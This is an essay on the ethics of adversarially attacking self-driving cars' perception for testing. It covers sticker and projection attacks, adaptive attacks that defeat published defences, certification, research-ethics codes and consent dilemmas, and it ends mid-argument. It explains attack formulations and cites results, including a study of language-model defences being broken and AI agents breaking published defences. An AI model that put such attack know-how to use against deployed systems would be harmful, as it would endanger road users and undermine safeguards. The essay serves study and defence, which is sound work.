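# The Ethics of Attacking Self-Driving Cars' Perception in Order to Test It

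## What it means to fool a self-driving car, and who does it

A self-driving car drives itself without human supervision. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, a driverless cab. By December 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver and were adding about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Everything such a car does depends on its perception system, which is made up of its sensors and the machine-learning models that turn their signals into a description of the road.

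A perception model that recognises stop signs almost perfectly may label one a speed limit sign after somebody puts a few stickers on it. Researchers cause such failures on purpose to study and repair them, and carmakers do the same to their own products. Activists and pranksters have confused robotaxis in cruder ways, sometimes with only a traffic cone. Whether it is ethical for any of them to do this depends partly on technical facts, because an error in one model may send a car through a junction without stopping or may not affect its driving at all.

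### From the sensors to the brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, describes the usual design as a chain of modules that starts with perception. Cameras supply colour and detail but do badly in the dark. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves; its picture is coarser, but it measures speed well and works in fog and rain. Machine-learning models turn these signals into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and usually a confidence score. The planning module then locates the car on its map, predicts where other road users will move, and computes a path and a speed. The control module converts the path into commands for the steering, the motor and the brakes.

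Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A detector labels a patch of the camera image "pedestrian", and a tracker links that detection to the ones in earlier frames. The prediction software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the lane, the planner lowers the target speed, and the controller applies the brakes. Each module treats the output of the one before it as correct, so a mistake in perception can cause a sudden stop or a collision.

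Fooling a car's detector often does not change how the car drives. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested the strongest published attacks for hiding stop signs from detectors. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from a car's position on the road, and fed the resulting detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The best attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time, yet the simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. It stopped because its tracker had already registered the sign before the attack hid it. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and the attacks were weak just beyond that distance. In one case the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

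Other parts of the car can also overrule a model. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Some attacks made a model output a wrong steering direction but had no effect on the car, because a rule discarded any proposed path that lay too far from the next GPS point on the route. Attacks that made the car stop carried over from one program to another much more readily than attacks that made it swerve. This difference matters ethically because an unwanted stop, though it may sound harmless, can endanger the driver behind.

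Extra sensors also offer some protection. Chi, Msahli and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, contrast Tesla's Autopilot, which relies mainly on cameras, with Waymo's cars, which add lidar. A printed pattern that misleads a camera model will not normally mislead a model that works on laser echoes. But the software that reconciles the sensors' readings can also be attacked, and Khan and colleagues built a simulated attack on two sensors at once to show this.

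A system-level effect is a change in what the whole car does, as opposed to an error in one model's output. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) separates attacks that aim to make the car fail in a particular way from attacks that cause an error in a model and leave the consequences to conjecture. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers rarely know whether an attack on perception makes a car do anything dangerous.

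Driver assistance differs from a self-driving car in that it steers or brakes while a human must supervise. On the scale engineers use to grade automation, from level 0 to level 5, driver assistance ends at level 2, and today's robotaxis are at level 4. Researchers tend to conflate the two. Wang and colleagues, for instance, introduce "autonomous driving" with the millions of Teslas that have Autopilot, which requires an attentive driver. Researchers have tested many published attacks using driver assistance systems, which they can buy or download, and a reader who applies all of those results to robotaxis will misjudge both the danger and the ethics. A supervising driver may catch an error and has at least agreed to watch for it, while a robotaxi passenger has not. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo passenger who was left helpless and in grave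 danger when vandals attacked the car. Passengers therefore count as bystanders, meaning anyone a test could affect who has not agreed to it.

### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial attack is an input that somebody has deliberately designed to make a machine-learning system err. The textbook version works on an image file. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label and $f_\theta$ the model, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers the model acquired in training. Let $J$ be the loss, a score that rises as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

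$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The attacker looks for the change, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that most increases the model's error. The mathematics is much the same as in training, but the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the altered picture looks unchanged to a person. To cause a particular error, such as "speed limit 45", the attacker instead minimises the loss for that label.

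A physical attack changes objects or light in the world and leaves image files alone, and here the formula falls short. The attacker no longer controls the pixels. A sign grows in the frame as the car approaches, tilts as the road bends, and looks different at noon and at dusk. A printer shifts the colours, and a change too faint for the camera to register is no change at all. So the attacker must find one alteration that works across the whole range of conditions. The usual way is to maximise the average loss over many of them:

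$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\, J\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \Big].$$

Here $T$ is a collection of possible views, each $t$ is one combination of distance, angle and light, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over them. The limit on $\delta$ also changes. The alteration has to stay on the object and use colours that a printer can reproduce, and since it cannot be invisible, it usually has to look innocent. It may not need to look innocent when nobody in the car is watching the road, which is why Wong and colleagues made no effort to hide their patterns.

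The formulas also require the attacker to know the model $f_\theta$. Carmakers keep their models secret, so Chi and colleagues assume a real attacker would practise on an open-source model that does the same job, hoping the attack also works on the carmaker's model.

The word "deliberately" in the definition separates attacks from accidents, but both can involve the same fault in the car. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), regular stripes can make a pair of cameras misjudge distance whether an attacker projects them or a builder puts up a fence. "These things can also happen naturally," said Sara Rampazzi, who led the research. One repair may cover both cases, which is one reason that people who attack cars professionally tend to describe their work as safety research.

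### The stop sign of 2018

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got a model to label it "Speed Limit 45". They reported it in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), and the peer-reviewed version appeared at a major computer-vision conference in 2018.

The team built the model it attacked and had full access to its parameters. The model was a classifier, which names the sign in a picture but does not find signs in a street scene. It covered 17 common American road signs and classified 91% of its test pictures correctly. In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted a success only when the model classified the clean sign correctly from the same position and classified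 the altered one as the speed limit sign. Stickers in an abstract pattern succeeded from all 15 positions, which is the source of the widely quoted 100% figure. A second design, which imitated graffiti, had a success rate of 66.67%.

For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign, and drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier misidentified the sign as they intended in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A second classifier, trained largely on German signs, made the intended error 80% of the time from fixed positions and 87.5% of the time from the moving car.

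These are strong results as measurements of a classifier, and they answered doubts at the time about whether changing distances and angles would spoil any physical attack. But they are weak evidence about driving, because a person drove the car and the phone had no connection to its steering or brakes. The researchers also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign was neatly framed. When they cropped at random instead, the attack's average success rate against the first classifier fell to 70%.

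Later accounts left out these limits. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, says the altered sign "can confuse an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint", but the experiment involved no autonomous vehicle. A more careful review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), cited work in which such signs did not fool object detectors, the models that find and label things in a whole scene and that cars more commonly use. It also noted that other attacks did defeat detectors. Eykholt and colleagues had already adapted their own method to attack one. Later researchers tested attacks on commercial cars, with mixed results.

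The study itself was mild. It involved some stickers, a phone, and a driver who could still read the sign. It is morally interesting because the team then published the method, which helps carmakers test their own models but also gives vandals somewhere to start. Ethicists and security specialists call knowledge or tools like this "dual use" because they serve both defenders and attackers. Wang and colleagues' work is a stronger example. They showed that earlier stop-sign attacks did not make their simulated car break the law, then designed one that did, raising the rate of violations by around 70%. Defenders need to know that such an attack is possible, but publishing it also informs attackers.

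### Who does it, and where

The safest place to attack a self-driving car's perception is a simulator. Wong and colleagues gave their ethics only a short paragraph because, to their knowledge, nobody uses the programs they attacked in a real vehicle. Recorded data, such as stored camera footage, is about as safe, but it shows only what a model would have output, not how a car would have moved. On a closed site, a test area from which the public is excluded, researchers can test real sensors in real light and see whether a real vehicle brakes. Testing on a public road also puts other people at risk. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps. This gap weakens the evidence, though it has so far limited the risk to bystanders.

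People who attack self-driving cars' perception differ in their motives and in whether they have permission. A carmaker's own testers attack its cars as part of their job, and the carmaker may also invite outsiders to do so. Attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before an enemy does, is called red-teaming. The permission distinguishes it from an ordinary attack. Carmakers also take part in published research. *Not a Software Bug or Hack* (Parker, 2026) reports that Toyota researchers worked with university teams to study how heat sources can blind thermal cameras. Many academics, however, attack commercial products without asking for permission. Campaigners stage a failure to persuade the public or a regulator that a car is unsafe. Protesters want to stop the car, and criminals want to rob, injure or extort.

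Some cases are hard to classify. In the autumn of 2026 a man in Denver repeatedly blocked Waymo robotaxis with his own car, trapped them with traffic cones, and threw eggs at them. Stumpf reported that police attribute about 30 incidents to him. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, noted that his car's registration leads to a company that supplies Lyft drivers, which hints at a grievance about jobs, but nobody has established his motive. It is also unclear whether he fooled the cars. Waymo's software treats a cone as the edge of a closed area, and in that sense the perception system read the cones correctly, even though no area was closed. This is not an adversarial attack by the strict definition, since no model erred, but it exploits a machine's predictable response to a false sign, and it raises moral questions similar enough to consider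 the two together.

Who acts and where they act combine to set the question that needs an answer.

| Setting | Maker's testers and invited outsiders | Uninvited researchers and campaigners | Protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation or recorded data | Will the maker repair what the test finds? | Whom should they tell first, and how much should they publish? | Hardly arises: a protest needs a public |
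| Closed site | Has everyone on the site agreed to the risk? | Does the result fairly describe the cars on sale? | Hardly arises |
| Public road | Can the maker's permission stand in for a bystander's? | Can a useful finding outweigh a risk that nobody else accepted? | Can a grievance justify stopping a car with people in it or behind it? |

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Florida announcement, found that projecting a pattern for half a second could trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. It also reproduced the effect in simulation at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour. The team tested at the University of Florida's controlled facility for autonomous vehicles and developed defences alongside the attack. It is hard to object to any of that, except perhaps to the publication. On a busy road, however, the same projection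 would endanger the vehicles behind by causing a sudden hard brake, as Rampazzi herself warns. The maker's engineers would have the owner's consent to do this, but not that of the driver in the next car. A protester would have neither, and would have to argue that the cause makes up for the lack of both. A robber would have no justification, and the remaining question is whether a published research paper made the robbery easier.

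People who have considered such cases disagree. Some think skilled people ought to attack these cars before criminals do, because nobody can fix a weakness until someone finds it. Others think testers may not put anyone at risk without that person's consent, however valuable the test is and however small the danger seems to the tester. Still others think fooling machines can be legitimate resistance. They argue that companies have put these cars on shared streets without asking the people who live there, so those people may sometimes respond by making the cars stop.

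## The case that defence requires attack

People who want skilled testers to attack self-driving cars before criminals do are relying on an argument with five premises:

1. Some people will try to fool these cars.
2. Ordinary testing does not find the failures that those people would find.
3. Attacking the cars does find them.
4. The findings reach someone who can repair the flaw.
5. The repairs prevent more harm than the attack risks.

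The first four are empirical, because evidence could refute any of them. The last is only partly empirical, because how much harm an attack risks or prevents is a matter of fact, but weighing a danger to one passer-by against a benefit spread over everybody else takes a moral judgement.

A rough inequality shows how the premises depend on one another. Let $a$ be the chance that somebody would exploit a flaw, $f$ the chance that a test attack finds it when ordinary testing would not, $r$ the chance that the maker then repairs it in time, and $H$ the harm that the exploit would have done. Let $h$ be the expected harm of the test itself to bystanders. Let $u$ be the expected harm from uplift, the extra ability that a publication gives to someone who wants to do harm. The test does more good than harm if

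$$a \cdot f \cdot r \cdot H \;>\; h + u.$$

The chances multiply, so one weak premise weakens the whole case. If each of the three chances is one half, the test prevents on average only an eighth of $H$. A small benefit is enough in a simulator, where $h$ is close to zero, but may not be enough on a busy road. The inequality also doesn't account for who bears the harm, so many people would reject it as a way of deciding whom to endanger.

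### Who would want to fool a car

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives three reasons for studying attacks. The first is security, since adversaries will attack a system if they gain from its failure. The second is that attacks reveal how a model behaves in the worst case, which random testing rarely does. The third is scientific, since changes that hardly affect people can make an excellent model no more accurate than chance, so attacks measure how far machine vision still is from human vision.

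These reasons differ in moral weight. Curiosity about human and machine vision can justify an experiment on stored images, but hardly one that endangers a cyclist. The security reason might justify some risk if the attackers exist, but Carlini and colleagues remark in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

Stumpf lists Waymo robotaxis that people have set on fire, smashed and ripped apart. But arson requires no knowledge of machine learning, and someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi can use a traffic cone. An adversarial attack would mainly attract someone who wants the car to keep going when it should stop, or who wants a crash to look like an accident. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) considers a sticker on a vehicle that makes a car's perception system see an empty road. It rates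 the impact as high, because the car may crash, the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get physically close, and the overall risk as high. The rating does not estimate how many people would try such an attack.

### A failure that a million trials would miss

The worst-case reason does not need a criminal. Carlini and colleagues illustrate it with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. Each trial succeeds with probability $1 - 10^{-9}$, so the chance that a tester sees at least one failure in a million trials is

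$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{10^6} \approx 0.0009995,$$

or just under 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases the tester sees a perfect record and cannot tell this system from one that never fails. An even chance of seeing a single failure would take about 693 million trials.

Suppose Waymo's cars made a dangerous perception error at random once every billion miles on average. The fleet was adding 4 million miles a week in December 2026, and at that rate the error would occur about once every 250 weeks, or nearly five years. The chance of seeing it in a given year would be about 19%. Over the fleet's first 270 million miles, the chance would have been about 24%, so the company would probably not have seen the error.

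The choice between counting miles and counting images matters a great deal. A car that averages 20 miles per hour and analyses ten images a second processes 1,800 images per mile, or about 7 billion a week for a fleet of this size. An error that spoils one image in a billion would then occur about seven times a week. The car's tracker would keep most of those errors from having any effect. Driving more miles is a poor way to find the rare failures that last long enough to change how the car drives.

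*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites a related estimate that, on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, a company would have to drive about 6.62 billion kilometres to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that its cars do better. At Waymo's current pace that would take about 20 years, and the company would presumably change its software many times in that period.

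An error's rarity in ordinary traffic does not protect against an attacker who can cause it at will. Suppose somebody finds a pattern that triggers the once-in-a-billion-miles error and sticks it on a stop sign that 100 robotaxis pass every day. If the pattern works half the time, it causes 50 failures a day. By chance, 50 failures would take 50 billion miles, or about 240 years of driving at the present rate.

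Carlini and colleagues also argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system fail, unforeseen randomness is unlikely to do so either. That is a good inference, but it does not work in reverse. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but the pattern that caused it may have taken a computer thousands of steps to find and may never occur in ordinary traffic. Some patterns have natural counterparts, such as the striped fences that can confuse pairs of cameras, and a tester who wants to present an attack as a finding about everyday safety should look for one. Without one, the attack matters only if somebody might use it, which again raises the doubt about motives.

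### What an attack finds that driving does not

Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, tested a camera-only steering network that comes with the CARLA simulator. They picked 40 scenarios that the network drove without any infraction, so an ordinary test would have passed it. They then searched by computer for coloured rectangles that, when painted on the simulated road, would push the car off its path. A lane violation added 2 points to a drive's penalty, hitting another vehicle 6 and hitting a pedestrian 9. With five rectangles the average penalty was 6.65. An older search method reached 4.73 and took 1,000 simulator runs per scenario, compared with 61 for the new one. The patterns also caused infractions in simulated rain and at sunset, though they were somewhat less effective there.

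So a clean test record can hide a serious weakness, and a search that takes fairly little computing can expose it. The network was a simple research controller, and how well such results carry over to real cars is a separate question. Yang and colleagues defend their work much as the five premises do, calling this research "absolutely critical" because cars that nobody has properly stress-tested could fail catastrophically. They chose simulation partly for ethical reasons, because nobody can use the method as it stands to cause a crash, and engineers can use it before a car reaches the road.

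Researchers also use attacks to find out whether a repair works. For *AdROD* (2026), a study of a defence for object detectors, researchers fixed a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road closed to public traffic. The patch had no effect on an undefended detector from 20 to 12 metres away, because the camera could not capture the pattern well enough. It hid the sign 78% of the time between 12 and 8 metres and every time between 8 and 4. The defence recovered detections that the patch had suppressed, which the team could not have learned without using the patch.

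### Defences that nobody had attacked hard enough

Research on defences supports the argument better than research on cars does. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. Each defence's accuracy under attack fell well below what its inventors had reported.

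Nearly all the inventors of these defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed around one particular defence, but their attacks were too weak. Hardly any inventors used adaptive attacks in 2017, and about a third did in 2018. By 2020 it was normal practice.

One defence used a separate detector for each category of object to reject doctored images. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive, since its inventors "seemed to have done everything right". But the inventors had tested it with an attack that also targeted irrelevant detectors, when it only had to fool the one for the label the model had chosen. An attack aimed at that detector cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

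Another defence deleted random parts of an image and reconstructed them before classification. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training (training a model on attacked images), and in a weak test the combination seemed to keep 50% accuracy under attack. The true figure was at most 32%, while adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding the defence had made the model less accurate under attack. A carmaker that made the same mistake would ship the weaker system thinking it was the stronger one.

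The study is limited as evidence about cars because twelve of the thirteen defences protected image classifiers and the other protected a speech classifier. The researchers also chose the defences for variety rather than at random. However, they reported every defence they selected, so they did not leave out any they failed to break. The result gives a company good reason to let outsiders attack its work, because the people who build a defence are poor judges of it.

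This argument gives much less support to an attack in traffic. Tramèr and colleagues put no bystanders at risk, because they worked on code and models that the inventors had shared. They knew of no deployed system that depended on these defences. They also practised coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer about a flaw privately and giving them time to fix it before telling the public. They contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences, and twelve teams replied and confirmed the results.

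Work from 2025 and 2026 shows the same pattern, with some exceptions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant study for cars, tested 11 defences against printed patches that hide pedestrians. It found that adaptive attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses". One defence, PAD, was largely unaffected, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. Two others also held up, because a patch that evades them becomes much less effective, but they were among the weaker defences against ordinary patches.

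Zheng and colleagues also provide direct evidence that attacks improve defences. They built a collection of 94,000 attacked images and retrained several defences on part of it. Average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds its targets, rose by about 15 points. One fast defence's score against a patch designed for clothing rose from 4 to 71, although the training images did not include that patch.

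Other recent results are further from driving. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) concerns defences that add decoy labels to an image classifier. Standard attack software steers the image towards a decoy label and then stops. This does no harm to the defended system, so the test severely overestimates the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known defences for language models, and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that defences meant to protect the privacy of training data have also been overestimated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field's history as a "persistent cycle" of proposed defences and adaptive attacks that break them. It counts adversarial training among the few defences that hold up, though this training reduces accuracy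 on ordinary images.

Attacking may also become easier. In 2020 Tramèr's team insisted that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) reported that AI agents broke between 13% and 21% of real published defences without human help. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's could probably break far more. Automated attacks would help a carmaker's testers, but they would also make it more likely that an outsider finds the flaw first.

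### What crash tests and penetration tests have

Defenders of attacks often compare them to crash tests. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both deliberately undermine confidence in a product so that someone can improve it. Independent crash-testers such as the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety buy cars from dealers and drive them into barriers with dummies in the seats. They don't need the maker's permission, because they own the car and nobody is inside or nearby. They also follow a published procedure, so the maker can repeat the test and dispute the result.

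Red-teaming a self-driving car follows the model of a penetration test, in which a company hires specialists to break into its own computer systems. The contract lists which systems they may attack, when, and whom to call if something goes wrong. The client expects their report and has staff ready to act on it.

An uninvited attack on a public road usually lacks all of this. The tester does not own the car, has not cleared the area and may have no way to stop the test once a car is approaching. No engineer is waiting for the results. If the test goes wrong, it hurts whoever is behind the car, whereas a botched penetration test mainly hurts the client who ordered it. Publishing the attack may also give criminals a new ability, which a film of a crash test does not.

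An uninvited researcher who buys a car and tests it on a closed site is in much the same position as a crash-tester. Researchers can do this with driver assistance, which comes with cars on sale. It is much harder with robotaxis because companies generally keep them in their own fleets, so an outsider has to ask for access, experiment on a substitute or test on the street. A company that refuses all independent testing has a weaker complaint when outsiders test without asking, but its refusal does not weaken the complaint of someone driving behind a robotaxi during a street test.

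### Could a mathematical guarantee replace the attack?

If engineers could prove that no attack works, nobody would need to try one. Such a proof would also be better evidence than any test, because a failed attack leaves open the possibility of a cleverer one. Researchers call it a certificate of robustness. If $A(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations of an image $x$, and $g$ is the defended model, the certificate guarantees that

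$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x).$$

One family of methods defends against a single square patch of known size. The defender prepares a set of masks that each blank out part of the image, so that at least one covers the patch wherever it lies. A clean image is certified if it gets the correct label under every possible pair of masks. Given a patched version of that image, the defender looks for a mask under which the label stays the same whichever second mask is added. The mask that covers the patch passes this test, while a mask that leaves the patch visible and gives a wrong label fails, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct label.

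This is a real proof, but it covers only some images. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an improved version on a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their model classified 81.3% of ordinary images correctly. It could certify 57.8% against a patch covering about half a percent of the picture, and 39.5% against one covering about 2%. A car on the road would also need the certificate to work on images that already carry a patch. For the larger patch, they could guarantee this for only 15.6% of images. On an easier collection with ten categories, that figure was 66.7%.

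The guarantee holds only when its assumptions are met. Zhou and colleagues report that two rival methods could not certify any image against two patches that each cover about 5% of it. The altered stop sign of 2018 carried several stickers, so a one-patch certificate would have helped only if they all fitted inside the permitted square. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, two certified defences for object detectors had an average precision of about 70 against a single patch, while the best defences without a guarantee scored above 85.

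Other certificates protect the whole image but allow only minute changes. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and certifies the result in about a tenth of a second, fast enough for real-time use. It guaranteed that at least 81.8% of pixels would keep their correct labels under any change of total size 0.1. Altering one colour value in one pixel by a tenth of its range uses up that allowance. Turning 100 white pixels black exceeds it more than a hundredfold, and a sticker seen from nearby covers many more pixels.

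Ghalan and colleagues make a stronger case for proof over testing. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car and then calculated how far the steering could drift as clear weather gradually turned into fog, night or low sun. One calculation covered 133 positions along a road at every intensity. Testing just ten intensities at each position, in every combination, would take $10^{133}$ drives. The calculation took minutes and, without any further driving, found conditions in which a network trained only in clear weather failed. It also gave preliminary evidence of failures at intensities between the ones a tester would normally choose.

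But these networks controlled only the steering, using one camera at a constant 20 miles per hour. The method could not handle rain, which the simulator renders partly at random, and nobody used it against stickers or projected patterns. It also requires the network's internal parameters, so an outsider cannot run it on a commercial car without the company's help. Ghalan and colleagues recommend it as a complement to simulation.

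Neural network verification is still difficult to scale up, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) says that it "remains an open problem". Guarantees for the rest of the car do not solve this problem. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that engineers can prove that a vehicle will respect physical limits only if its estimates of the world are wrong by no more than a known amount. An adversarial attack may break that assumption, and the field has no comparable proof that a car has understood a complicated scene.

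For now, certificates can make some attacks unnecessary. A carmaker with a proof that its system withstands one small patch needs to test such a patch on a real sign only to check that its software matches the proof. It still has to test attacks with two patches, a larger patch or a beam of light, and it can start in a simulator.

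## The case that no one may be put at risk without agreeing

The argument for attack rests on adding up harms and benefits, so it can justify a test that endangers one person for the sake of many. Its critics hold that a driver who happens to be behind a robotaxi during a test has a claim not to be put at risk without agreeing, and that benefits to other people do not cancel this claim. In their view, the tester has to get her agreement or arrange the test so that she isn't there.

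### From medical experiments to computer networks

This view is clearest in the rules for research on people, which came out of medicine. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers withheld effective treatment from poor, rural black men in the United States long after it was generally available, to avoid interrupting the project. *The Belmont Report* (1979), by a national commission that Congress set up in 1974, cites the study as an injustice and sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot, which in practice requires informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing likely benefits and minimizing likely harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

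Both a bystander and a safety researcher could appeal to beneficence. The commission quotes the physiologist Claude Bernard's rule against injuring one person, whatever the benefit to others, which the bystander could cite. But it then points out that avoiding harm requires knowing what is harmful, and that finding out may expose people to risk, which the researcher could cite.

In *The Menlo Report*, Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012) adapted the principles to research on computers and networks. They added a fourth, respect for law and public interest, which asks researchers to find out which laws apply, to be open about their methods and to answer for the results. They also extended respect for persons to people whom the research affects but does not target, which would include the driver behind the robotaxi.

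Informed consent requires people to be notified, understand the notice, agree freely and be able to withdraw. A driver on a busy road cannot withdraw from a test she doesn't know about. *The Menlo Report* explains that a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and people receive an explanation afterwards where appropriate. A street test is impracticable if the tester has to ask every passing driver. But an attack that makes a car brake hard in traffic poses more than minimal risk, so it does not qualify for a waiver.

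Sometimes a company can consent for its customers. Waymo might try to do so for passengers through its terms of service, although a passenger who agrees to a ride has hardly agreed to an experiment. Waymo has no contract with people in other cars. Street tests also raise a problem of justice, because researchers should not choose a population for convenience. The tests would take place where robotaxis already operate, so residents of those cities would bear the risk for the benefit of future passengers everywhere.

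### How a review board can miss the people

In the United States, an institutional review board must review federally funded research on human subjects. The federal rules define a human subject as a living individual about whom the researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A researcher who projects a pattern at a robotaxi obtains data about the robotaxi, not about the driver who has to brake behind it, so on a literal reading the study has no human subjects. The board may approve it without asking about the driver, and many computer researchers never seek review because they think the rules do not apply to them.

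*The Menlo Report* proposes asking whether research could harm people, regardless of what or whom it studies. It also warns that review boards with little technical expertise may mistakenly exempt a risky study. A board member who doesn't know that half a second of projected light can trigger emergency braking is unlikely to ask about the danger to drivers behind the car. Carmakers, hobbyists and activists may not be subject to board review at all.

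A board at the University of Minnesota overlooked people who were much closer to the experiment. The experiment concerned the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Developers called maintainers check proposed changes to the kernel, known as patches. *Here's Why University of Minnesota is Getting Banned From Contributing to Linux*, published by It's FOSS, reports that Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student, and Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor, wanted to know whether somebody could hide a vulnerability in a patch that looked like an improvement, which they called a "hypocrite commit". In August 2020 the team sent such patches to kernel developers under false identities, according to a timeline from the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board that Machek (2021) quoted in a reply to the board. The team had not asked the Linux community for consent.

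Kohno, Acar and Loh note in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) that both the researchers and their board missed the connection to human subjects. The team was submitting flawed code to measure whether people would notice the flaws.

In April 2021 more doubtful patches arrived from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, complained that the group was wasting developers' time and banned its submissions. Developers then reviewed the university's earlier work, which included nearly 400 bug fixes (HotHardware, *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*). They found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main kernel (TechRadar, *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*). The researchers withdrew their paper, and their department apologised for an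 "inappropriately designed" project (*Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, 2021). Hantke and colleagues count the affair among the controversies that led security conferences to adopt ethics policies (*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, 2026).

The damage was modest, mainly wasted hours and lost trust. The team also had a reason for secrecy, because a maintainer who expects a flawed patch will look harder for it. But it could have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling the reviewers, just as a company can hire penetration testers without telling its staff. A road tester has even less excuse for secrecy, because the tester is studying the car, and warning the drivers behind it or keeping them off the road would usually not affect the results.

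### An implant and a robotaxi

Kohno and colleagues, two security researchers and a philosopher, wrote several dilemmas to show how people who reason carefully can reach opposite conclusions. They compare consequentialist ethics, in which an act's results determine whether it is right, with deontological ethics, which is based on people's rights and their duties to one another. They don't recommend either over the other.

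In their first dilemma, researchers discover a security flaw in a wireless medical implant that adds ten years to a patient's life. The maker has gone out of business, and nobody can repair the flaw. To keep the problem simple, the authors stipulate that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and that publishing it would teach other researchers nothing. The team must decide whether to disclose it to everyone or to no one.

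A consequentialist would keep quiet about the flaw, because patients who heard about it might have the implant removed and lose the ten years, or keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never come. On the duty-based analysis, the researchers must tell patients, who have a right to informed consent about their treatment even if most would rather not know. Duty-based reasoning is therefore not always the more cautious kind, since here it favours disclosure even though that may shorten lives.

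A street test can pose a similar dilemma. Suppose a university team has found, in simulation, a projected pattern that should make a company's robotaxis brake hard. The company will not lend the team a car, and will not repair the flaw until somebody demonstrates it on a robotaxi in service. Nobody can warn the other drivers. The team can project the pattern 100 times or abandon the test. Each projection would expose a different following driver to a 1 in 10,000 risk of injury. If the team abandons the test, criminals will use the flaw to injure ten of the city's million road users. If it goes ahead, the company will repair the flaw in time to prevent these injuries.

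For a consequentialist this is easy. The expected number of injuries from the test is

$$100 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.01,$$

against ten without it. The test prevents a thousand times as much harm as it risks, and a team that refuses lets ten people get hurt in order to keep its own hands clean.

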